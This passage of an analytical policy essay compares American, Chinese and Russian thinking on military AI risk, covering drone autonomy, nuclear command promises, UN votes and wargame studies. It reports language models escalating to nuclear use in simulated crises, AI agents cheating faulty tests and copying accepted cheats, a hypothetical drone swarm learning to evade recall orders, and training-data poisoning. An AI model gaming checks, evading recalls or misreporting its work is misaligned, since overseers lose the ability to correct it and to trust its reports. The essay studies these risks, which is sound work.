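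The software the ministry plans for its headquarters would shape decisions without formally making them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reconstructs the plan from Russian military publications. An AI component would forecast how fast an attack will advance and how many losses to expect, then map out alternative courses of action for both sides. The commander would choose, but only among options the program had drawn up. This resembles the "information cocoons" that some Chinese authors fear.

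Technical weakness limits the danger for now. Russian specialists put their military's text-analysis software at levels 1 to 3 on the standard nine-level scale of technological readiness, which is early research. Demand for it is likely to be strong, because commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time on paperwork. Image recognition is far ahead, at levels 6 to 9, so Russian AI is currently much better at finding targets than at advising commanders.

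### Interference and escalation

Russian officers write readily about enemies taking over or deceiving their systems. Glukhov imagined troops receiving orders in a perfect imitation of their commander's voice. In a June 2022 article that CNA also translated, Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov and two co-authors argued that a more complex command system has more vulnerable points for an enemy to destroy. They were describing the systems of a technologically leading state, but the reasoning also applies to Russia's. Russia likewise asks for maximum security against unauthorised access in its UN submissions.

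The war has given Russia good reason for this concern. Its troops used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and artillery positions. CSIS reports that a doctored version spread in early 2025 and secretly sent out users' locations and files. The fear, as in the 2012 American directive, is of losing control to other people.

Sergeantov and his co-authors described future crises as largely artificial, created by an American-led West that weakens a country before using force. China's official papers similarly blame escalation on the ambitions of rival powers. An author who thinks crises are planned has less reason to ask whether opposing AI systems could start one by accident.

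According to the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), other Russian writers lean toward seeing AI as a threat to strategic stability. One fear is that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts, though a drone that did so on orders would not be a case of lost control. The survey also finds that military authors and scholars of international relations form two communities that only occasionally overlap. Both could overlook a problem like the accidental clash in the strait, because understanding it takes knowledge of the software and the politics.

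### Thin evidence after 2022

The evidence on what officers think now is weak. Burenok's article is from 2021 and Glukhov's from 2022, before large language models became widely available. Bendett found that by May 2023 military academics had published relatively little about generative AI. He thought they were probably updating their arguments in classified settings, since the military's research institutions prioritize following foreign developments in AI.

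Publications from 2025 show continued interest in risk, at least in technical terms. In *Methodology for assessing risks of artificial intelligence technologies application*, Nikolaev and Abramov (2025) propose a way to assess the risks of using AI in the analytical work of military headquarters. Both work at a military university of radio electronics. In *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, Zatsarinny and Ivanov (2025) discuss problems Russia must solve to bring AI into its armed forces, with particular attention to American policy. Neither paper's title or summary mentions systems that resist their operators. CSIS also cites a 2025 article in *Military Thought*, but it is about technical standards for automated command systems and would be unlikely to discuss AI resisting its operators.

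The available evidence doesn't show that Russian officers stopped worrying after Glukhov. Bendett notes that the ministry has been researching the consequences of using AI in combat and promoting ways to manage the risks. CNAS adds that less data was made public after the invasion. A handful of translated articles can show that an idea appeared in the General Staff's journal, but not how many officers share it or whether anyone acted on it.

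### What jamming does to the principle

The war in Ukraine has made Russia's stated commitment to timely human intervention harder to keep. Most drones need a radio link to send video to the operator and receive commands. A jammer near the target can break this link in the last few hundred metres. If onboard software has already locked on to the target, the drone can complete the attack without the link. The operator can then no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian car drives into the drone's path, and human control is limited to decisions made earlier.

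Each further step toward autonomy makes military sense. Software that can hold a target for a minute without a signal is more useful than software that can hold it for five seconds. The next step is to let the drone search an area and pick a target of a given type. The pressure toward autonomy comes partly from enemy jamming, but CSIS reports that Russian drone units also compete for radio frequencies and regularly jam one another.

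In December 2022, Putin said that AI should be used more actively at all levels of military decision-making, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). He added that the war had shown that the most efficient weapons operate quickly and almost automatically. Defense News reports that by August 2024 the Defense Ministry was fitting automatic target tracking and remotely controlled weapons to equipment returned from Ukraine for repair. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Russia is trying to automate the entire "kill chain", from finding a target to destroying it.

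In practice, Russian drone forces still rely on human control with limited autonomy, according to CSIS, which drew on military journals and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels. CSIS cites a Russian colonel's estimate that unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions, but that figure reflects how important drones are, not how autonomous they are. In the widely used Glaz/Groza software, a drone operator marks a target with one click, a program calculates how to aim the guns, and an officer passes the result to the artillery. This process used to take hours and now takes minutes. Loitering munitions already have automatic target recognition and guidance, but outside observers often cannot tell whether a person or the software chose what a particular one hit.

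Jamming also does not make autonomy inevitable, because an operator can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block. Russia uses such drones, and Mako reports that they struck the outskirts of Kharkiv for the first time in late February 2026. The operator sees live video and can call off the attack until the last moment. This is the best example of Russia's principle in practice, although the cable limits the drone's range.

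Mako writes that Russian operators have used their control over drones to deliberately hunt civilians, a practice that has become known as a "human safari". Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than the year before. These attacks badly damage Russia's claim that its technology makes war more lawful, but they are not evidence of AI escaping control, because the drones did what their operators wanted.

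The data that Russia now collects could affect its future weapons more than any statement in Geneva. In 2025 the defence ministry began to build a database of drone video, operators' commands and strike results, partly to train AI. Each recording carries the operator's personal number, which makes results harder to fake, so Russia should have less of the falsified data that Lim expects to mislead Chinese military AI. But a model can still learn the wrong behaviour from accurate data. The database began as a record of the losses that drones inflict on the enemy. If engineers reward a model for matching the most destructive operators, it will learn to favour destructive attacks, and it will learn little about when to hold fire unless the database also includes attacks that operators rightly called off.

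## The promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch

The United States and China have both promised that a human, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine also reserves that decision for a person, the president, although it doesn't mention AI. The three countries are closer to a shared rule here than on any other use of military AI. But the rule is narrow, because it doesn't prevent a person from basing the decision on a machine's mistake.

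### How a false warning could reach a president

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people that a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. It must be able to deliver a genuine order during a war, and it must never allow a weapon to be used without one.

AI could enter this network at four stages. The first is warning, where satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track what the rockets release. AI could help distinguish a launch from a forest fire. In assessment, it could combine these signals with intelligence reports to estimate who is attacking and with how many missiles. In planning, it could match weapons to targets and draw up options for a president to choose from. At the last stage, AI could give the launch order itself. Analysts quoted in *Chinese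 thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) describe a similar range, from faster detection of nuclear attacks to launchers with more autonomy.

Suppose the clash between the drone swarm and the foreign frigate has put both countries' nuclear forces on alert. Sunlight reflects off high cloud above one country's missile fields, and the other country's satellites detect five bright points. The warning software, which was trained on simulated attacks because there were no real ones to use, classifies the points as missiles. A second program combines that result with the naval clash, which it treats as a sign of hostile intent, and estimates a 97 percent probability of an attack. A third draws up three options for retaliation, all of which must begin within eight minutes. The president asks a general whether the warning is reliable, and the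 general says yes because the three systems agree.

Whatever the president does next will be a human decision. But the second and third programs agreed with the first only because they relied on it, so the general had only one piece of evidence, though it looked like three.

A false alarm of this kind occurred on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report wrong, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radars saw nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could compare the satellite report with the radar data, and he knew the warning system well enough to distrust it. Software that merged the two sources into a single score would have prevented that comparison, and a neural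 network that nobody can explain would have been harder to second-guess.

AI could also have helped Petrov if it had identified the supposed missiles as sunlight. It could make a false alarm more or less dangerous, depending largely on whether people can still check its answer against another source.

### The American promise, from policy to a proposed ban

The first American version of the promise covered part of this problem. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the crews who carry out a launch order, and "informing" covers warning and assessment, including the general's briefing. But the review did not explain what a person in the loop has to do, so the general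 who trusted three programs would still meet the requirement.

A posture review applies only as long as an administration stands by it. In October 2024, a White House framework accompanying NSM-25 turned the review's promise of human control into a prohibition on agencies. That prohibition probably lapsed when NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25.

Congress put a narrower version into law. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 says US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy mostly covers how orders are carried out. If an AI system gave a false warning and the president ordered a launch in response, this would not violate the policy, because the order would be genuine and human crews would carry it out. The act sets no penalty for violating the policy and no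 test of compliance.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would replace the declaration with a ban. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft prohibits using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, sought such a ban in 2023. Including "detonation" is useful because a human could order the launch of a weapon whose software then controls whether it explodes.

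The draft leaves out nuclear targeting. A separate bill, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026, would ban AI from targeting as well. In the false alarm, that ban would apply to the third program, which decided the president's options. A president with eight minutes is unlikely to think of a fourth option, so the person or program that writes the list has a large influence on the decision.

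The committee's caution makes some practical sense, because nuclear planners have long used computers to calculate flight paths and keep warheads from interfering with one another, and a loosely worded ban could prohibit harmless tools of this kind. But Congress could exempt calculation and still require people to choose the targets. Even the narrower ban may not become law. The House committee's version of the act is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association says the Senate provisions face an uncertain path.

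### What Biden and Xi agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House account, quoted in *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly.

The promise was a sentence in the summary of a meeting. Neither president signed a treaty, and the statement provides for no inspections and gives no instructions to the people who build warning systems. Its political value is that either government would be embarrassed if others caught it breaking the promise. But a violation would be hard to detect, because the software in a nuclear command post is among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

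The wording is also narrower than the American formula because it covers the decision but not the actions that inform it. So both countries could truthfully say that they had kept their word in the false alarm.

In September, China declined a broader promise than the one Xi accepted in November. At a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding pledge to keep human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign (GZERO Media, 2024). The pledge was part of a longer document, so China may have objected to something else in it.

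The United States has since repeated its promise under a new president. In a joint statement to a UN committee on 31 October 2025, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France reaffirmed their "long-standing commitment to maintain human control and involvement" in both informing and executing nuclear decisions. They did not mention the understanding with China, and they complained of one nuclear state's "significant and opaque build-up", plainly meaning China.

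China's position is less clear. Its November 2025 white paper calls for human control but does not single out nuclear weapons. Yuan's May 2026 brief cites no joint reaffirmation and still relies on the 2024 wording. It recommends that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council combine their separate commitments into one.

### What Chinese experts fear

Yuan's brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts, surveys Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons. Yuan finds that trust in AI remains fairly low and that analysts insist on human intervention in nuclear command. Their reasons largely match those in the defence journals, including errors that nobody can explain and too little time to decide. They also warn that an enemy may have corrupted the data that AI analyses.

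An opponent, or a third party that wanted a war between two others, could plant false examples in the data used to train a recognition system, so that it later misidentifies objects. Someone could also disguise mobile missile launchers after training so that the system misidentifies them. Either method could produce a false warning without anyone touching the launch controls.

As in the defence journals, some of the worry is about American AI that works as intended. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relies on hiding some of them on trucks and in submarines. If AI helped American satellites and sensors find these weapons, the United States might be able to destroy most of them in a first strike and shoot down the rest. This would not be a loss of control, but it would make a loss of control more dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its weapons within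 minutes has reason to fire on the first warning. This danger is also an argument for Gillibrand's bill, because the Senate draft would still allow the sort of targeting that involves finding an enemy's launchers.

The mixing of nuclear and conventional forces adds to this danger. Some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and the two forces may share bases or command links. An American attack on a headquarters that controls both could look like the start of an attempt to disarm China, even if it was aimed only at conventional forces. An AI system assessing the attack would have to infer American intentions from physical evidence that might be the same either way.

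China has promoted agreements under which states would not use AI-enabled weapons against one another's strategic assets. Such a rule could make a crisis safer. It would also protect China's smaller nuclear arsenal, which helps explain its support.

Despite these fears, Yuan reports that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear deterrence will remain stable. They see no clear sign that any nuclear state intends to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and they expect AI to change conventional war more. Yuan found little public information on AI in China's nuclear command, and most of the Chinese literature discusses American and Russian systems.

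### Perimeter and the Russian president's decision

Russia inherited Perimeter, a system that critics of automation often treat as a warning. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985 to ensure that the country could retaliate even if an American strike had killed its leaders. Western writers call it Dead Hand, a name that suggests a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself.

The best-known account, David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes a less automatic system that the leadership could activate in advance during a crisis. A few duty officers in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with their commanders and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If so, they could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers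 and rejected it.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning and fears dying before he can respond is under pressure to fire at once. If he knows that others can retaliate later, he can wait to see whether the warning is false. Perimeter therefore gives him more time to decide, which a promise of human control does not do.

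But the officers in the bunker are a weaker safeguard than they seem. They would have no contact with anyone who could correct them, and they would depend on the sensors for evidence that a war had begun. An officer who doubted the readings, as Petrov did, would have little else to consult. The state would also choose officers it expected to carry out the order.

The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Little is publicly known about how Russia has modernised it, including whether it uses any machine learning. The original design followed fixed rules, so a faulty sensor could make it fail, but it could not acquire a goal through training. Russian politicians also find the uncertainty about the system useful. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of the Security Council, alluded to Perimeter by its nickname, Dead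 Hand, in a public quarrel with Trump, which makes sense only if that uncertainty is meant to frighten people.

Russia's official principles of nuclear deterrence, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. They list circumstances that could justify such use, including "reliable" information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia. The word "reliable" requires somebody to judge the information, but it does not specify how, or whether software may make the judgement first.

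A weapon may also keep travelling long after a president decides to use it. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo, and the United States complained in November 2025 that Russia had tested it while a UN disarmament committee was meeting, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, but its flight lasts only about half an hour. A torpedo crossing an ocean could travel for a day or more, steered by software and mostly out of radio contact, and the war could end before it arrived. The Biden–Xi wording would not clearly rule out such a weapon, because a human would have decided to use it. The Senate's ban on automated decisions to detonate comes closer to ruling it out.

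### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico tried to turn the separate promises into a general standard. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Britain, France, Israel and North Korea also voted against it.

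The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also explains the danger better than any of the national promises. It warns that AI could distort the information leaders see and leave them less time to respond, and that its errors, hallucinations and biases could lead to the accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. However, General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

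Washington, London and Paris objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The objection had merit, because the text mentions mainly benefits for disarmament and omits the possibility that AI might catch a false alarm. Switzerland raised a similar concern but voted for the resolution. India and Japan also wanted more balance and abstained, and India added that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. A wish for balance therefore does not fully explain why the United States voted against the resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the vote to the Trump administration's dislike of international controls on a technology in which it wants to dominate.

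Russia's delegate objected that nuclear AI should not be separated from the wider strategic balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss it. The delegate also called the resolution premature because governments share no definition of AI or of human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The lack of definitions is a problem, and the Swiss also thought the text neglected what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. But governments can agree that a launch order must come from a person without agreeing on what AI is, and Russia already has that rule at home. Its objection fits its general refusal to let other states set the standard for judging Russian weapons.

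China abstained on Mexico's resolution, which asks nuclear states to publish their policies. Its statement before the committee vote was about a different resolution, from Japan, but may well explain the abstention. China opposed attempts to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard and said that each country should disclose what suits its own conditions. Voting against Mexico's resolution would have been awkward for China, because the text takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and urges others to make similar ones. The text also cites the British and French commitment. Russia is the only permanent member of the Security Council for which it cites no promise.

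Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious during negotiations and that the nuclear states had still not supported it. Mexico did keep the subject under discussion, because the Assembly decided to put it on the agenda again for the session that began in September 2026.

### Which dangers the promise covers

A ban on automated launch deals well with one kind of accident, in which a machine launches a nuclear weapon without anyone ordering it. This would be the worst possible unintended engagement. No government has much reason to accept that danger, which is probably why governments find it fairly easy to renounce automated launch.

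The promise does less about unintended escalation. It leaves the final launch decision to a person, who might well refuse to launch. But the frigate incident and the alerts that follow could still happen, and AI could still shorten the time for each response. By the time the president is asked to decide, most of the choices that would have prevented the crisis are no longer available.

Whether the promise covers the erosion of human control depends on the version. A president who approves whatever the screen recommends would satisfy the literal wording of the Biden–Xi statement. The American wording is better because it includes the actions that inform a decision, and the UN resolution explicitly mentions the problem. None of the three sets a minimum time for the decision or requires separate evidence. A useful rule would require officers to see the satellite and radar readings separately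 before any software combines them. Under that rule, the general in the false alarm would have noticed that the radars showed nothing.

None of these texts mentions misalignment. The UN resolution's list of technical weaknesses includes malfunctions, intrusion and biases, but not a system that has learned the wrong goal. Requiring a human to decide on launch would stop such a system from firing, but the system could still mislead that person. For example, engineers might reward warning software for catching every simulated attack and penalise false alarms only slightly, since a false alarm in a simulation harms nobody. The software would then learn to confidently classify doubtful flashes as missiles. A navy can find out that its drones keep missing recalls, but a warning system encounters almost no real attacks, so the first clear sign that its engineers had rewarded the wrong thing might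 come during a crisis.

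## How the three compare, and whether their fears match AI behaviour

The table applies the three-part test for acknowledging a risk (naming it, explaining it and requiring action) to each state's public texts, and separates official writing from articles by officers and researchers. It leaves out nuclear launch decisions, which all three governments reserve for a person.

| Risk | United States | China | Russia |
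|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | Official: names it, explains it, and requires tests and limits | Official: diplomatic papers name it and ask states to keep weapons under human control, without binding the PLA. Semi-official: journals name and explain it | Official: UN papers name accidental harm to civilians and list means of control, from which each state may choose. Semi-official: a colonel explains how a machine could choose illegal actions |
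| Unintended escalation | Official: the weapons directive does not name it, and the Pentagon dropped "escalatory" from its AI principles | Official: names it but blames the ambition of states. Semi-official: journals name it and explain it in detail | Official: does not clearly name it. Semi-official: some writers see AI as a threat to strategic stability |
| Erosion of human control | Official: names faulty interaction between people and machines and requires readable displays, but only for weapons. Semi-official: an Army lawyer explains the gap | Official: asks for human control but largely leaves out intelligence software. Semi-official: journals name and explain it, and propose education | Official: does not name it. Semi-official: a colonel names it and proposes legal protection for officers who reject a machine's advice |
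| Misalignment | Official: requires "steerable" AI and an off switch, but neither names nor explains the danger | Official: "evolution" comes close, but only as one of five features a banned weapon must have. Semi-official: the *PLA Daily* names loss of control and traces AI flattery to training | Official: does not name it, but asks for a way to deactivate weapons. Semi-official: two officers warn of machines that rewrite themselves and explain part of the cause |

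Only the American treatment of unintended engagement meets the whole test. Elsewhere, the texts that explain a danger best, such as the Chinese articles on escalation, tend to have the least authority. The American weapons directive and NSPM-11, the White House's 2026 memorandum on AI, bind the armed forces but explain little beyond ordinary malfunctions.

### Three ideas of what goes wrong

American texts treat loss of control mainly as an engineering failure, with a commander legally responsible for using the weapon. This approach produces firm requirements, because engineers can measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target. It works badly for dangers that arise without any malfunction, such as the clash with the frigate.

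Chinese military writers more often ask whether a commander can trust the machine, and whether leaders can still stop a crisis once machines take part in it. Their doubts about stopping a crisis depart from an older confidence that Beijing can control the course of a conflict. That confidence was always weaker for nuclear crises than for conventional ones, according to Bresnick. The articles on AI therefore extend an existing doubt to conventional war. Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force, for example, write that AI will "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Concerns about political command come mainly from foreign analysts.

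Russian officials concentrate on who is responsible for a weapon and who sets the rules. A Lieber Institute article groups Russia and the United States among the "traditionalists", who hold that the law of war binds states and people, so machines need no law of their own. But the United States has published a detailed standard for its own weapons, while Russia insists on each state's right to set a standard and has published little of its own.

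Russia's reliance on responsibility also has a legal weakness. Russia invokes command responsibility under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew of the crimes, or had information that gave them reason to expect them, and failed to prevent them. The patrol swarm that learned to avoid recall orders is not a subordinate in this sense. Even if a court treated it as one, a commander who had only seen it behave well would have had no reason to expect trouble.

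### Why the texts differ

One explanation is each country's position in the AI race. Chinese writers worry about American weapons that work too well, and Russian diplomats suspect that the leading countries will write standards to hold back everyone else. But Americans also see a rival's success as a danger. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) lists five ways in which military AI could raise the risk of war between the two countries, and the first is that better capabilities could give China a military edge.

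A country's position in the AI race poorly predicts the limits it asks for. Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, even though it is behind and a treaty could restrict the leaders. China, which is ahead of Russia, supports a narrow ban. A country's position therefore explains what it says about its rivals' machines better than what it says about its own.

Relations between soldiers and politicians are another possible cause. They help explain how much each state publishes, since Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to its weapons directive and no comparable body supervises the PLA. They do less to explain which dangers the texts describe. PLA authors seldom write about disloyal machines, though a party army might be expected to worry about them most. The Russian evidence is too thin to test this explanation.

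The writer's job and audience explain more than national outlook, which cannot account for differences within one country. Chinese diplomats blame escalation on ambitious states, while Chinese researchers blame fast machines that nobody understands. Russian diplomats told other governments that no working autonomous weapon existed, three years after a Russian colonel had asked for laws on when such a weapon must stop attacking. Diplomats protect their government's freedom of action, researchers have reason to describe unsolved problems, and a directive has to set requirements that officials can check.

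Writers with similar jobs also describe similar dangers across borders. An American Army lawyer, a Russian colonel and several Chinese academics all describe people approving whatever the software proposes. But genre doesn't explain everything, because the three governments still disagree when they all write for the United Nations. The most likely explanation is that genre determines which dangers a text describes, but the limits a government will accept depend on its strategy.

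### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have tested part of the Chinese argument about escalation by letting language models, the technology behind chatbots, lead imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, which Rong and Hu cite in their *PLA Daily* article on AGI. Eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (an invasion, a cyberattack and no incident) and ran each combination ten times. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

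All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. In the scenario with no incident, the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind the jumps.

The four models that developers had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm rarely chose nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 ordered none, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without this training chose them about 7 percent of the time, and once gave the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, partly because small changes in the instructions can alter a model's behaviour.

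In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed how large that effect can be. They repeated the no-incident scenario with one small model, Mistral 7B. When they asked it to consider de-escalation before acting, its average score fell by 57 percent and it ordered no nuclear strikes. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But their request added fewer than fifty words to the prompt, so a hurried officer's wording might also make a model more aggressive.

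Newer models used nuclear weapons far more readily in the crisis game Payne designed for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on Cold War rivals. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

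Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a summary from Payne's university, King's College London, mentions only threats of nuclear strikes, which understates the result. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

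In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match against the other models. When a scenario had a time limit, its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, and it won 75 percent of its games.

Payne also included accidents. The program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising a nuclear-level move by one to three steps, and only the player who made the move knew that the increase was unintended. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war through such accidents, once after choosing strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Chinese researchers fear much the same accident when a state tries measured escalation.

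The rules probably account for much of the aggression in these games. Each turn, the player who escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a player with enough territory won. Both players could see the results of earlier turns, so a capable player had good reason to keep escalating. Like the patrol swarm, the models did well on a score that left out most of what mattered, in this case nearly all the harm nuclear war would cause.

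Models were less aggressive in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which did not involve winners or territory. It asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were much more common, and together with use they made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Payne's figures imply that about 40 percent of moves were at the nuclear level, although that category also includes alerts and posturing. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions, but it supports the suspicion that Payne's rules encouraged escalation.

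Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might reverse the recommendation. The Chinese writers who call AI unpredictable are right about these models. But predictability is not enough, because the most consistent model in crises, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

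Models also recommended nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. English-language tests may therefore reveal little about software in a Chinese or Russian headquarters. The developer's nationality is also a poor guide to how a model will behave, because the most escalatory of the eight models, GLM, and the least escalatory, ERNIE, are both Chinese.

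None of these experiments tested a system that an army has fielded. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its behaviour. The image-recognition software that guides drones is a different kind of AI. The cause of the escalation is also uncertain. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from academic writing, which discusses how wars escalate more than how they de-escalate. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-led nuclear powers, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the cause.

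The games also had no human players, so they do not show whether a leader would have followed the machine's advice. Payne told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said such models already advise human strategists. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by speeding up a crisis, worsening people's blind spots and flooding leaders with information. Researchers could test that claim only in games with human players.

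For these reasons, the experiments are better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, takes this view of AI wargames in general and recommends them as stress tests. If a model starts a nuclear war in a game, that shows it can recommend one, but a model that doesn't escalate in one game might still do so in another.

### When one agent cheats

Militaries also want AI systems to work in teams, and the best evidence on how misbehaviour spreads through a team comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Each agent had to write code and submit it to a set of tests, one of which was faulty and always failed correct code. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to report any task they could not complete.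 Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When a team's instructions mentioned that code passing the tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained any examples.

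Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, possibly because the rejected code showed them how. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. With the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when the record showed that it had been accepted.

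In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But the cheating did not always continue. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

Every task in the study was a programming problem, one OpenAI model accounted for about 80 percent of the agents, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The models also behaved very differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

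The closest military parallel is a team of AI agents that prepares targets at a headquarters. Suppose two independent sources must confirm each target, and a program checks whether both entries are filled in. An agent with only one source rewords the report and enters it as the second source. The program accepts this, and other agents that can read the file begin to do the same. The naval officer with the ninety-second countdown then sees two confirmations for every target, although many have only one.

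A drone swarm could develop a similar problem if its drones learned from shared patrol logs. If the navy's software marked a patrol as successful even though the drone had missed its recall, the other drones could learn to do the same. Vaid's results give engineers a reason to check for this, though they do not show that drones would do it.

### Which national texts would cover it

The American weapons directive would help with the swarm, because it tells testers to look for behaviour that nobody designed. It would not apply to the team at headquarters, whose software recommends targets but is not part of a weapon. NSPM-11, which requires agencies to be able to monitor what their AI does and the results, would apply there. But an agency that checked only the obvious measure of success would find two sources for every target, and would miss the problem unless someone read the reports.

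Chinese journals propose testing components first alone and then together, which is the right approach here, though the proposal isn't binding. The *PLA Daily* proposal for "cognitive alignment" among combat units could make the problem worse, because a cheat accepted into their shared knowledge would reach every unit.

China's diplomatic papers and the two Russian officers attribute the danger to machines that learn or rewrite themselves in use. Vaid's agents ran on released models with fixed internal settings, so they did neither, and their behaviour changed because of what they read. Freezing software before deployment is the natural precaution against a self-modifying weapon, but it would still leave an army exposed to this kind of failure.

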